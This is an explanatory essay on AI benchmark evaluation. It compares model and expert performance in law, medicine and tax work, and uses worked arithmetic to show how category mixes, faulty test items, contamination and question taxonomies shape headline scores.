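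GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, as law students had done in a similar experiment. The federal judges gave the precedent less weight and tended to favour the sympathetic defendant. Tests on many other models largely confirmed the result. GPT-4o outperforms the judges if answers are scored against the precedent, but does worse than they do if the standard is what experienced judges decide. Posner and Saran leave open which standard is better, since legal theorists have long disagreed about whether judges should depart from the law to avoid a bad result. The human baseline is also small, with only about eight judges per version of the case.

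### Licensing exams and script concordance tests

Medical licensing exams mostly require choosing the single best answer, and Med-Gemini reached 91.1% on MedQA's exam-style questions in 2024. In a script concordance test, the examinee judges how a new finding should change a doctor's mind. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) describes it as a test of reasoning in ambiguous or uncertain situations, scored by how well the answers agree with those of an expert panel.

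Suppose a patient has sudden chest pain and the doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung. The doctor then learns that the patient took a long flight last week. The test asks how this affects the likelihood of a clot, on a scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). In the usual scoring method, an answer's credit is the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. With a panel of ten, the credit might be:

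| Answer | Experts who chose it | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 or −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (no change) | 3 | 0.50 |
| +1 | 6 | 1.00 |
| +2 | 1 | 0.17 |

Disagreement among the experts lowers a typical expert's score but not the highest possible score, because a candidate who always predicts the most popular answer still gets 100%. A doctor who answers like a random member of this panel would average 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 1.00 + 0.1 × 0.17, or about 77%. A model's score of 68% on such a test may therefore be much closer to a good doctor's score than 68% on a licensing exam would be.

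McCoy and colleagues built a benchmark of 750 such questions from ten sets of medical tests. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, they tested ten models and compared them with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (doctors who have finished that training). OpenAI's o3 scored 67.8%, GPT-4o 63.9%, o1-preview 58.2% and DeepSeek-R1 55.5%. The models matched or beat students on several of the tests but didn't reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

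This is better evidence for a gap than a low score alone, because experienced doctors took the same tests and did better. The preprint *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* notes that o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o on these tests, unlike on other medical benchmarks. McCoy and colleagues found that models trained to reason chose extreme answers too often and failed to recognise when a finding should change nothing. They suggest that this training may make models less flexible under uncertainty. But o3, also a reasoning model, scored highest of the models, so the training doesn't always have that effect.

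Some of the shortfall may come from how the models use the scale. In the example, a model that answers +2 gets 0.17 points instead of 1, even though +2 correctly indicates that the flight makes a clot more likely. Asking models only whether a finding raises, lowers or doesn't change the likelihood would show how much of the shortfall remains. Misjudging the strength of a finding still matters in practice, since a doctor who overreacts to minor findings will order unnecessary tests.

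### Where marking changes the medical results

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 cases, following each case from the first symptoms to the final diagnosis. Early in a case, a doctor makes a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain what is known so far. The models often failed more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions. They did best on the final diagnosis, when the case description contains most of the evidence.

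Much of this contrast comes from the marking, so it supports the claim about ambiguity less strongly than it first appears to. The model must select every option that applies, and a single mistake counts as a failure, so small error rates add up, as they do in Agents' Last Exam. On a measure of accuracy that appears to give partial credit, scores were about 21 points lower for differential diagnosis than for final diagnosis, which is still a sizeable difference but much smaller than the gap in failure rates. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off, and no doctors answered the same questions.

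*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a study of hospital records for patients with acute poisoning, found almost the reverse pattern. DeepSeek's differential diagnoses earned a nearly perfect average of 4.98. Physicians were better than the models at stating the current diagnosis, averaging 4.86. GPT-5.1 tended to list the correct diagnosis without putting it first. Thoroughness helped the models because they were writing a list and explaining it, whereas in Rao and colleagues' test, listing an extra condition could turn a good answer into a failure.

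Treatment decisions better fit the usual claim that models do well on lookup but less well on judgment. *Performance of large language models in urological decision support* tested four models, including GPT-4, on European guidelines for kidney and urinary stones. All four had median scores close to full compliance, with no significant differences between them. These questions are close to lookup because the guideline already states what to do. *Large language models for complex decision-making in colorectal cancer with peritoneal metastases* asked ten newer models what to do next for patients whose bowel cancer had spread to the lining of the abdomen. The models' answers fully agreed with the reference decision 49.1% to 63.0% of the time.

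In the cancer study, the models' average rate of full agreement with the reference was 56.4%. It fell to 45.5% under a stricter rule that penalised omissions, most of which were details the prompt hadn't clearly asked for. Again, there was no reliable difference between the models. The result therefore supports the idea that models score lower on judgment, but not the idea that judgment tests separate them better. The two studies can't measure the gap precisely because they cover different diseases and use different marking. It's also unclear how often a second cancer team would have agreed with the reference.

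### Diagnosis cases where models beat doctors

The strongest evidence against a general weakness in judgment comes from MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents alongside a paper in *Science*. Several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and debating possible diagnoses. Unlike a model answering an exam question that supplies all the case details, the system has to decide what to ask, which tests are worth their cost and when it has enough information to commit to a diagnosis.

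| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalists with references | Generalists without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 22% |

The Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives these figures and adds that the system scored 80% on US emergency cases, compared with 47% for physicians. It also cut the estimated cost of testing to between a half and a third. Models can evidently do well with incomplete information, at least if they can ask for more and the case has a known diagnosis.

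In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected that the 21 generalist physicians in an earlier version of the work, who scored 20% against the system's 85.5%, had no access to textbooks or colleagues. In the new study, access to references raised the generalists' score by 14 points and narrowed the gap from 61 points to 47. The study doesn't address the objection about colleagues. Specialists or a team of doctors from several fields would usually handle such difficult cases, and the comparison didn't include them, as the Chinese outlet IT之家 notes in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026).

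The models' 47-point lead on the hard cases may also partly reflect recall rather than judgment. Many published cases are difficult because the disease is rare, and a model that has read about thousands of rare diseases has an advantage over a general practitioner who has never seen one. The models may even have read some of the published cases in training. Both explanations are weaker for the emergency cases, which represent common visits and come from hospital records. The models led by 33 points on those cases, for which generalist doctors are a more reasonable comparison.

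Those doctors were still working in a simulation and couldn't see or examine patients. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the test didn't establish whether patients would have done better. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital. IT之家 reports that much of the improvement came from the underlying models, so the system's design isn't the main reason for its success. It also reports that the system did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

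Single models can also beat doctors. A different study in *Science*, described by epocrates, found that OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on several diagnostic tasks, including real emergency cases. Its lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available. Its score on 143 published cases depended heavily on what counted as correct. It listed the correct diagnosis first 52% of the time and somewhere in its list 78.3% of the time. Counting near misses as well raised the figure to 97.9%.

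Narang, in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, identifies the model in the diagnosis study as o1-preview, the same model that scored 58.2% on the script concordance tests, below experienced doctors. The two findings therefore can't differ because one study used a better model. The diagnosis study scored answers against what the patient turned out to have, while the concordance tests scored them against what a panel of doctors thought at the time, on a scale that penalises overstatement. A model can be good at finding the disease but bad at predicting how much weight doctors would give each clue.

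Diagnosis is also only one part of medical judgment. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, praises the study but notes that o1 gave second opinions on diagnoses and didn't make decisions in real time or manage patients. A doctor with the right diagnosis still has to choose a treatment, and the bowel cancer study suggests models are less dependable at making that choice. On HealthBench Professional, though, GPT-5.4 outscored physicians.

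### Tax work

A lot of finance and tax work sounds like lookup but can require judgment, because clients' records can be incomplete and clients don't always know what to ask. An agent may have to deal with these problems while finding a figure in a filing, applying a published rule and doing some arithmetic. Surge AI built DAYJOB: Tax, released in October 2026, around such problems. Its 50 assignments have a median of 30 files each and require the agent to produce a tax return, a technical review or advice for the client.

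In one assignment, Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. US homeowners can exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. Both dates meet this condition, but she will stop meeting it around the end of August 2027. A good adviser would warn her about this deadline in case the sale is delayed. OpenAI's Astra never mentioned it in five attempts, while Claude Opus mentioned it every time.

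The rule about two years in five is easy to find, and working out Anna's deadline takes only simple arithmetic. It takes judgment to realise that she needs to know the deadline. In other assignments, the important fact is easy to miss in the files. One client believes that his company operates only in Alabama, but its crew log records work in five states, so it could owe tax in all of them. If a test asked directly for Anna's deadline or the list of states, both would become lookup questions.

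Even the best current models rarely passed, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 passing 10.8% of the time, Claude Fable 5.1 9.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 9.2%. To pass, an attempt has to meet at least 95% of the criteria that tax experts wrote for the assignment. On an assignment with 40 criteria, an agent could miss two and still pass. If it had an independent 87.5% chance of meeting each one, it would miss five on average and pass 10.8% of the time, the same rate as Sonnet 5.5. The low pass rate is therefore compatible with work that is mostly right. The strict threshold is reasonable for finished work, because a client may be unable to use a tax return with five errors, but it understates what the models can do.

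Task length is another possible explanation. An agent that reads dozens of files and prepares a full set of documents has many chances to make a mistake, even if each step is routine. The criteria cover calculations and supporting evidence as well as judgment, and the overall pass rate doesn't separate them. It also doesn't show how often a human tax adviser with the same files and deadline would pass.

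This is another benchmark on which the leading models score low, and the top three are too close to rank. If each model made five attempts at all 50 assignments, their scores correspond to 27, 24 and 23 passes out of 250. Surge AI also sells data for training and evaluating models, so it benefits when a benchmark reveals a weakness that developers will pay to fix. That is no reason to dismiss the results, but an independent test with human scores would be more convincing.

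### How much of the gap remains on current models

The tests use very different models, answer keys and human comparisons.

| Test | What counts as right | Best result from | Model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LexGenius | The one agreed option | DeepSeek-R1 | 64% | 88% |
| Script concordance | The expert panel's opinion | o3 | 67.8% | Senior doctors scored higher |
| Hard journal cases | The published diagnosis | MAI-DxO | 83% | 36% |
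| Emergency cases | The recorded diagnosis | MAI-DxO | 80% | 47% |
| DAYJOB: Tax | At least 95% of expert criteria | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.8% | No comparison |

LexGenius found a large shortfall in law, averaging 23 points, but it was no larger for judgment than for lookup, and the models tested are now far out of date. Question difficulty explains the pattern better than the distinction between judgment and lookup, since R1 did worse on exam questions than on questions written by another model. The results of the other legal studies depend on which answers are counted as correct. For example, GPT-4o's lead over the federal judges on precedent would disappear if the judges' own decisions were the standard.

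In medicine, contrary to the usual pattern, models outscore doctors at diagnosis when the true answer is known. They lead by 33 points on ordinary emergency cases and by 47 on very hard ones, although specialists would probably narrow the second lead. Models fall short when the answer key is expert opinion. They probably trail doctors only modestly on script concordance tests, given how those tests are scored, and o3's score doesn't show whether that gap still exists. On complex treatment decisions, newer models fail to agree fully with the reference about 44% of the time, though some of that disagreement might also occur between two good doctors.

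The latest models clearly do badly in only one of these fields, tax, where they fail about nine attempts in ten. Long tasks and strict marking could also explain more of the failures in tax than in the other fields. A fairer test would give tax advisers and models the same files, with separate scores for finding the stated facts, applying the rules correctly and raising problems the client hadn't asked about.

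## How easy categories raise a headline score

A headline score is the average of a model's accuracy in each category, weighted by that category's share of the questions. With shares w and accuracies a, the score is w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …, so a large category can determine most of it.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions about contracts, of which 700 are lookup questions and 300 are judgment questions. A developer tests an old model and a new one.

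| Category | Share | Old model | New model | Points added to the headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 70% | 80% | 98% | 12.6 |
| Judgment | 30% | 40% | 45% | 1.5 |
| Headline | | 68% | 82.1% | 14.1 |

Lookup accounts for 12.6 points of the 14.1-point gain, partly because it has more items and partly because the model improved more on it. Even if lookup made up only half the items, it would account for 9 points of an 11.5-point gain.

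Suppose a law firm's work has the opposite mix, with 30% lookup and 70% judgment. The new model would score 0.3 × 98 + 0.7 × 45, or 60.9%. The drop of 21.2 points equals the change in the lookup share (40 points) multiplied by the gap between the two accuracies (53 points). The mix affects the overall score more when a model's category scores are further apart, and has no effect when they are equal.

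Someone who knows only the headline score can't do this calculation. Even if the developer also publishes the 70/30 split, a score of 82.1% could come from a model that answers every lookup question and 40% of judgment questions correctly, or from one that answers 74% of lookup questions and every judgment question correctly. On the firm's work, the first model would score 58% and the second 92%.

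### Averaging over items or over categories

Some benchmarks average the category scores instead of the items, so every category counts equally. The new model's headline score would then be 71.5% instead of 82.1%. But the result depends on how many categories the makers create, so this method isn't necessarily fairer to the small category. If they split lookup into clauses, dates and parties, and the model scores 98% on each, the average of the four categories is 84.8%, higher than the 82.1% average over items.

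Averaging over categories instead of tasks can make little difference to a ranking. *GENEB* (2026) compared 40 models of DNA sequences on 100 tasks in 13 categories, and the two methods produced almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.988. Scores changed most for specialised models whose performance varied widely across categories, as expected from the arithmetic.

Even when a ranking is stable, models with similar overall scores can differ in their skills. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared pairs of language models with nearly equal overall scores in English. Their totals differed by a median of 1.24 points, but when the researchers grouped the questions by skill, the models' profiles differed by a median of about 5 points.

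### When a different mix changes the ranking

Suppose a rival of the new model scores 90% on lookup and 60% on judgment. The new model leads 82.1% to 81% on the benchmark, but the rival leads 69% to 60.9% on the law firm's work. The two would tie if lookup made up about 65% of the questions. A reversal like this is possible only when each model is better in one category, because a model ahead in both would lead whatever the mix.

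SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real software problems, offers an actual example. Its categories are based on how long software developers estimated each fix would take, not on lookup or judgment, but the arithmetic is the same. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives results by estimated length for 88 model entries, including Inkling Small and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

| Estimated time to fix | Tasks | Inkling Small | Claude Sonnet 5 |
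|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 94% | 84% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 80% | 77% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 43% | 76% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 33% | 67% |
| All tasks | 500 | 82.2% | 79.6% |

Inkling Small has the higher headline score because 91% of the tasks take less than an hour. Sonnet 5 would lead if more than about 16% took longer, which is realistic. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), about 22% of the tasks in the original SWE-bench, from which the 500 come, would take more than an hour. With that share, Sonnet 5 would score about 79% and Inkling Small about 76%, assuming each model did as well on the original tasks as on tasks of similar length among the 500.

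The headline gap of 2.6 points is also small enough to be due to chance. The gap on tasks longer than an hour is 33 points, more than three standard errors even with only 45 tasks. For someone with long tasks to hand over, this small category is more informative than the headline score.

The tasks also come from few projects. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, note that nearly half come from the web framework Django and that five projects supply over 80%. A company could reweight the scores by project as well as by length, but it would have no score for its own private code.

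The mix of task lengths now has little effect on the best models' scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97% of the shortest tasks and 98% of those that take one to four hours, so changing the mix of these lengths would move its score by a few points at most.

### Why progress can appear to stall

Once a model is near the maximum score in the large category, its headline score rises more slowly even if it keeps improving elsewhere. Suppose the developer of the contract model releases a third version. Lookup stays at 98%, because the answer key is wrong on the remaining 2%, and judgment rises by another five points to 50%. The headline score rises by only 1.5 points, to 83.6%, after rising by 14.1 the time before. Someone looking at a chart of headline scores would think progress had nearly stopped, even though judgment improved as much as before.

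Anthropic's models showed a milder version of this pattern on SWE-bench Verified. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, the headline score rose 5.6 points, from 76.4% to 82.0%. The score rose from 88% to 90% on tasks of under 15 minutes and from 40% to 64% on tasks of one to four hours. That 24-point gain came from ten more solved tasks, so it added only two points to the headline score.

If a headline score is slow to rise, models may have stopped improving, or they may be improving only in a category with too few items to affect the score much.

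### Medical exams sorted into knowledge and reasoning

Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, sorted 12,609 questions from 11 medical benchmarks into knowledge and reasoning. A knowledge question might ask which element causes a certain disease in livestock, while a reasoning question might describe a patient's symptoms and test results and ask for the best treatment. They trained a small language model to do the sorting, using questions that experts had labelled. Its labels matched the experts' on 81% of a held-out sample, though this doesn't show whether the two categories are sound. The model classed 67.2% of the questions as knowledge and 32.8% as reasoning, close to the 70/30 split in the contract example.

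By this classification, reasoning questions make up 98% of MedBullets, 65% of MedQA, 9% of MedMCQA and 4% of PubMedQA. Two developers who each report a "medical" score may therefore have tested almost entirely different kinds of question.

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 58.5% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.3% | 64.3% | 71.7% |
| o4-mini | 77.0% | 68.9% | 74.4% |

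These models are now old, but their scores show the effect of weighting on real data. Reversing the mix would lower DeepSeek-R1's headline score by 3.8 points, to 67.9%. The effect is much smaller than in the contract example because the gap between the categories is 11 points instead of 53.

Thapa and colleagues conclude that gains on these benchmarks come mostly from better factual recall, but reasoning contributed more to the gain between OpenAI's two models in the table. From GPT-4o to o4-mini, the knowledge score rose by 4 points and the reasoning score by 10.4. Weighted by their shares of the questions, knowledge added 2.7 points to the headline score and reasoning added 3.4. Reasoning therefore supplied more than half the gain, even though it made up only a third of the questions.

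The gap between knowledge and reasoning also depends on a mix, in this case the mix of exams within each category. One of the 11 benchmarks, MedXpertQA, is very hard. It supplies 40% of all the reasoning questions but only 9% of the knowledge questions. Separating it from the other ten gives these results for o4-mini:

| Questions | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA | 41.7% | 45.0% |
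| The other ten benchmarks | 81% | 86% |
| All 11 | 77.0% | 68.9% |

The model did better on reasoning in both groups but worse on reasoning overall, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. It arises here because so many of the reasoning questions come from the hard exam. When MedXpertQA is excluded, all five general-purpose models that Thapa and colleagues list score higher on reasoning than on knowledge.

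This doesn't prove that reasoning is easier for the models. The other exams also differ in difficulty, and o4-mini did slightly better on knowledge in MedQA and better on reasoning in questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. But the pooled scores can't establish that models are worse at medical reasoning, because leaving out one exam reverses the comparison.

The share of knowledge questions may not be enough to interpret a score either. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) measured how evenly models perform across the subdomains of 19 benchmarks. They found that overall accuracy on PubMedQA shifted substantially as performance across its subdomains became more even, while accuracy on BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, was comparatively stable. Thapa and colleagues classify almost all of PubMedQA as knowledge questions, so the topics within a category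 can matter too.

### Faulty hard items pull a headline down

Faulty questions can lower a headline score. Suppose 60 of the 300 judgment questions in the contract benchmark have an answer key that rejects every good answer. The new model's 45% on judgment questions would then mean that it got 135 of the other 240 right, or 56.3%.

Deleting the faulty questions raises the headline score from 82.1% to 87.3%, but part of that rise comes from lookup's share of the items growing to 74%. If judgment had kept its 30% share, the headline score would be 85.5%. Of the 5.2-point rise, 3.4 points come from correcting the judgment score and 1.9 from making the benchmark easier (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding).

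When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark, and OpenAI discarded those with vague descriptions or unfair tests. GPT-4o's best score then rose from 16% to 33.2%, but the new set also had fewer long tasks, so OpenAI compared scores within each length category. An easier mix alone would not have changed those scores, but they rose, which fits the removal of impossible tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, an earlier and easier selection, scores within each category appeared not to change, so its higher headline score came from the mix.

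Many faulty tasks remained in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation that the description didn't specify. For example, one set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out.

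The 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the benchmark, well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. A model that scored 80.9% without passing any faulty tasks would have solved 97% of the sound ones, so progress could have been slow because few solvable tasks were left.

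Yet by September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% in Vals AI's tests, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks. Perhaps the engineers were too pessimistic, or strong models can guess unstated requirements from the surrounding code. OpenAI's audit suggests that leaked solutions also raised the score, which faulty tests had lowered. Every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for some tasks, so it had seen that material in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one it recalled which version of Django had introduced the option that the tests required.

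The tests can also be too strict or too lenient. OpenAI had recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It later audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Many tests were too strict, but others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. Human reviewers found this second fault in 9.4% of the tasks, while an AI-assisted review found it in 4.1%. Readers therefore can't tell from the share of broken tasks whether the headline score is too high or too low.

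### What "inflated" can mean

The inflated scores that Ni and colleagues describe are caused by contamination. Contamination makes a score too high even for the benchmark's own mix of categories, as do lax tests that accept bad work.

The contract model's 82.1%, by contrast, is accurate for the benchmark's mix of 70% lookup and 30% judgment. If the benchmark's makers wrote 1,000 new questions in that mix, the model would score about 82% again. The number is misleading only when someone reads it as a score for another mix, such as the law firm's. For a firm whose work is 90% lookup, it would be too low, since the model would score 92.7%.

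The word "inflated" is better kept for scores that would fall on new items with the same mix of easy and hard items. Calling a headline score inflated because the benchmark has many easy items implies that there is a correct share of easy items, but that share depends on what the score is used for. A developer who presents an 82% score on mostly lookup questions as evidence of legal judgment can still be at fault for misdescribing the score.

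The two problems need different remedies. Reweighting the categories corrects a mismatched mix but not leaked answers, which inflate the category scores themselves. New questions correct for leaks, but if they have the same mix of categories, the headline score will be just as poor a guide to the firm's work.

### What a report has to publish

To reweight a score, a reader needs the number of items in each category, the model's accuracy on each, and a confidence interval for each accuracy. The number of items matters as well as each category's share of the total, because a category with few items can have the largest weight after reweighting.

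The standard error of a reweighted score is √(w₁²a₁(1 − a₁)/n₁ + w₂²a₂(1 − a₂)/n₂), where w is now a category's share in the reader's own work and n is its number of items in the benchmark. For the new contract model, the 95% intervals are:

| Score | 1,000 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment alone | 45% ± 5.6 | 45% ± 17.8 |
| Headline at 70/30 | 82.1% ± 1.8 | 82.1% ± 5.8 |
| Reweighted to 30/70 | 60.9% ± 4.0 | 60.9% ± 12.5 |

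Reweighting roughly doubles the uncertainty because it puts most of the weight on the category with fewer items. With 100 items, the result is too imprecise for the law firm to use. Even with 1,000, the model's five-point gain in judgment is only 1.2 standard errors if the two models' results are independent, so it could easily be due to chance. Comparing the models question by question would be more precise, which is a reason to publish results for individual items too.

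Akhtar and colleagues also recommend that benchmark makers report uncertainty. Thapa and colleagues do so for some of their models, such as the small model Llama 3.1 8B, which they give a range of 47.4% to 49.4% on knowledge and 34.6% to 37.5% on reasoning. They also break the results down by exam and question type together, which was needed to show that MedXpertQA was responsible for the gap. Vals AI gives the number of tasks of each length, so readers can see that only three tasks are longer than four hours and that a score of 67% on them means two passes.

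A report should also list any items the testers left out and why, so readers can estimate the effect on the score. Epoch AI states on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it runs 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 don't work reliably on its systems. Leaving those out could raise a score by at most 3.2 points, if a model solved all 484 and none of the 16. The actual effect is probably far smaller, since 11 of the 16 had been solved in at least one earlier run and the omission changed GPT-5 Mini's score by only 0.1 points.

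## How the choice of question categories changes the conclusion

A law firm that wants to reweight a headline score for its own work needs the test questions sorted into categories. Someone has to choose the sorting scheme, called a question taxonomy, and that choice can change which weakness a model appears to have, even though its answers stay the same.

### Three ways to sort legal questions

LegalBench, a benchmark mostly about US law, bases its question types on the steps of a lawyer's reasoning. The six types are issue spotting, rule recall, rule application (explaining how a rule fits the facts), rule conclusion (giving the outcome), interpretation of legal texts, and rhetorical understanding (analysing legal arguments). All questions in a task share one type.

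LawBench, a benchmark about Chinese law, sorts its tasks by cognitive level into memorising, understanding and applying. The levels come from Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to plan lessons and exams. LawBench leaves out the three higher levels in the modern version of the taxonomy, which are analysing, evaluating and creating. It therefore has no separate level for evaluating, the one closest to judgment.

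*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) grades each question on several scales instead of putting it in one category. Its method, ADeLe, has 18 scales that run from 0 to 5 or above. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two are volume, which is based on how long a competent person would need, and atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared before. A written rubric describes each level with three examples. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

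A sorter might label three questions about the warehouse contract like this:

| Question | LegalBench | LawBench | Highest ADeLe scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much notice must a party give? | Interpretation | Understanding | Attention and scan; volume |
| Which statute covers late building work? | Rule recall | Memorising | Knowledge of applied sciences, which includes law |
| Was the delay reasonable? | Rule application or conclusion | Applying | Identifying relevant information; critical thinking |

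None of the three schemes separates lookup from judgment. The notice question is a lookup task, but LegalBench puts questions based on CUAD's contract clauses under interpretation, so a high interpretation score may be weak evidence of judgment. ADeLe has no scale for how much experts disagree, so a disputed question and a settled one could have the same profile. Some taxonomies sort whole benchmarks instead of individual questions. Ni and colleagues sort them into general, domain-specific and target-specific benchmarks, which puts every question in a law benchmark into the same category.

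### The same 80 answers sorted twice

Suppose a model answers 80 questions about contracts and gets 56 right. One researcher sorts the questions by task and another by contract length.

| Sorted by | Category | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Finding a clause | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Task | Interpreting a clause | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Length | Short contracts | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Length | Long contracts | 20 of 40 (50%) |

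The first researcher reports that the model is weak at interpretation, and the second that it is weak at long documents. Sorting by task and length together shows what happened:

| | Short contracts | Long contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a clause | 27 of 30 (90%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Interpreting a clause | 9 of 10 (90%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

For contracts of the same length, the model interprets clauses as well as it finds them. It scored lower on interpretation only because most of those questions came with long contracts. A law firm that read the first report might have a lawyer answer every interpretation question, when splitting long contracts into sections could work better. If every interpretation question had come with a long contract and every other question with a short one, nobody could have told whether the question type or the contract length lowered the score.

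Small categories make these comparisons uncertain. With 40 items and a score of 60%, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/40), or 7.7 points, so the 95% interval is about 60% ± 15 points. The 20-point gap between finding and interpreting has a margin of just under 20 points, so it is barely distinguishable from zero. Comparing the two tasks within each length gives a gap of zero, but with a margin of about 18 points, so a real weakness in interpretation is still possible. Halving these margins would take four times as many questions. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

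### Disagreement about labels

Two careful people can reasonably disagree about whether a question is lookup or judgment. In the trampoline case, for example, the judge asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". Corbo (2026), in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents*, likens this kind of question to looking up a dictionary entry, but also notes that choosing one definition over another involves discretion.

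Even experts with a detailed codebook disagree. Bean and colleagues had two reviewers classify each of 46 benchmark papers on 30 questions, such as how the makers chose their test items. Average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For a question with two options, that means the two reviewers would give the same answer about 76% of the time.

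ADeLe's labels seem more reliable. Five people rated a sample of questions, and their agreement on the 18 scales averaged 0.83, where 1 means identical ratings and 0 means ratings as scattered as random ones. If random ratings are spread evenly over the six levels, 0.83 corresponds to a typical spread of about 0.7 of a level. The five then agreed on a single set of ratings, and GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with that set.

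Random labelling errors make the gap between lookup and judgment scores look smaller. Suppose a model gets 90% of lookup questions and 50% of judgment questions right, there are equally many of each, and a random 19% of each kind are mislabelled. Thapa and colleagues' classifier disagreed with experts on medical questions at that rate. The questions labelled lookup would score 82.4% and those labelled judgment 57.6%, so a 40-point gap would look like about 25 points. Errors that aren't random can have the opposite effect. If sorters tend to label easy judgment questions as lookup because the answer seems obvious, the remaining judgment questions are harder and the gap looks larger.

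Vague definitions add to the disagreement. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of benchmark papers defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. So only about 41% of the papers had a widely accepted definition. Most of the concepts also combined several abilities, which Bean and colleagues recommend measuring separately. They also suggest saying what doesn't count, for example that repeating a memorised answer isn't reasoning.

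### Difficulty mixed up with kind

A category can have a low score because its questions are harder, even if the model has no special weakness in that kind of task. In Thapa and colleagues' medical data, one very hard exam made reasoning look weaker than knowledge. Microsoft's *ADeLe* notes that the same model can score above 90% on one test and below 15% on a more demanding one, although both are presented as measuring reasoning. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* says this resolves a long debate about whether AI can reason, because the two sides relied on tests of different difficulty.

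Zhou and colleagues' ratings also show that some categories contain only easy questions, while others test abilities beyond the intended one. TimeQA and TimeDial, two benchmarks of reasoning about time, make low demands on every scale, so a high score is weak evidence of skill at harder problems. A set of Chinese civil service exam questions is meant to test logical reasoning but also makes considerable demands on most of the other scales.

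ADeLe accounts for question difficulty by estimating the level at which a model succeeds half the time. For each scale, the researchers use only questions on which no other demand is higher, then fit a curve to the success rate at each level. On questions dominated by knowledge of natural science, Llama-3.1-405B got 62% right and had an estimated ability of 4.3. If the benchmark contained 500 copies of each level-5 question, the model's average score would fall below 40%, but its ability estimate would stay at 4.3.

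This correction needs a lot of questions, since only 3,785 of the 16,108 qualified for the natural science estimate. Zhou and colleagues also had very few good questions at level 5 or above, and the best of their 15 models, all from early 2025 or before, already got a fair share of the level-5 questions right. The scales have no upper limit, but testing newer models would require a harder set of questions.

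### Categories chosen after the results

A researcher who has already seen the model's answers can keep regrouping the questions until a weakness appears. If someone tries 20 unrelated groupings and none is truly related to the model's performance, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant gap at the usual 5% level. Real groupings overlap, so the risk is usually lower, but readers can't judge it if the report mentions only the grouping that showed a gap.

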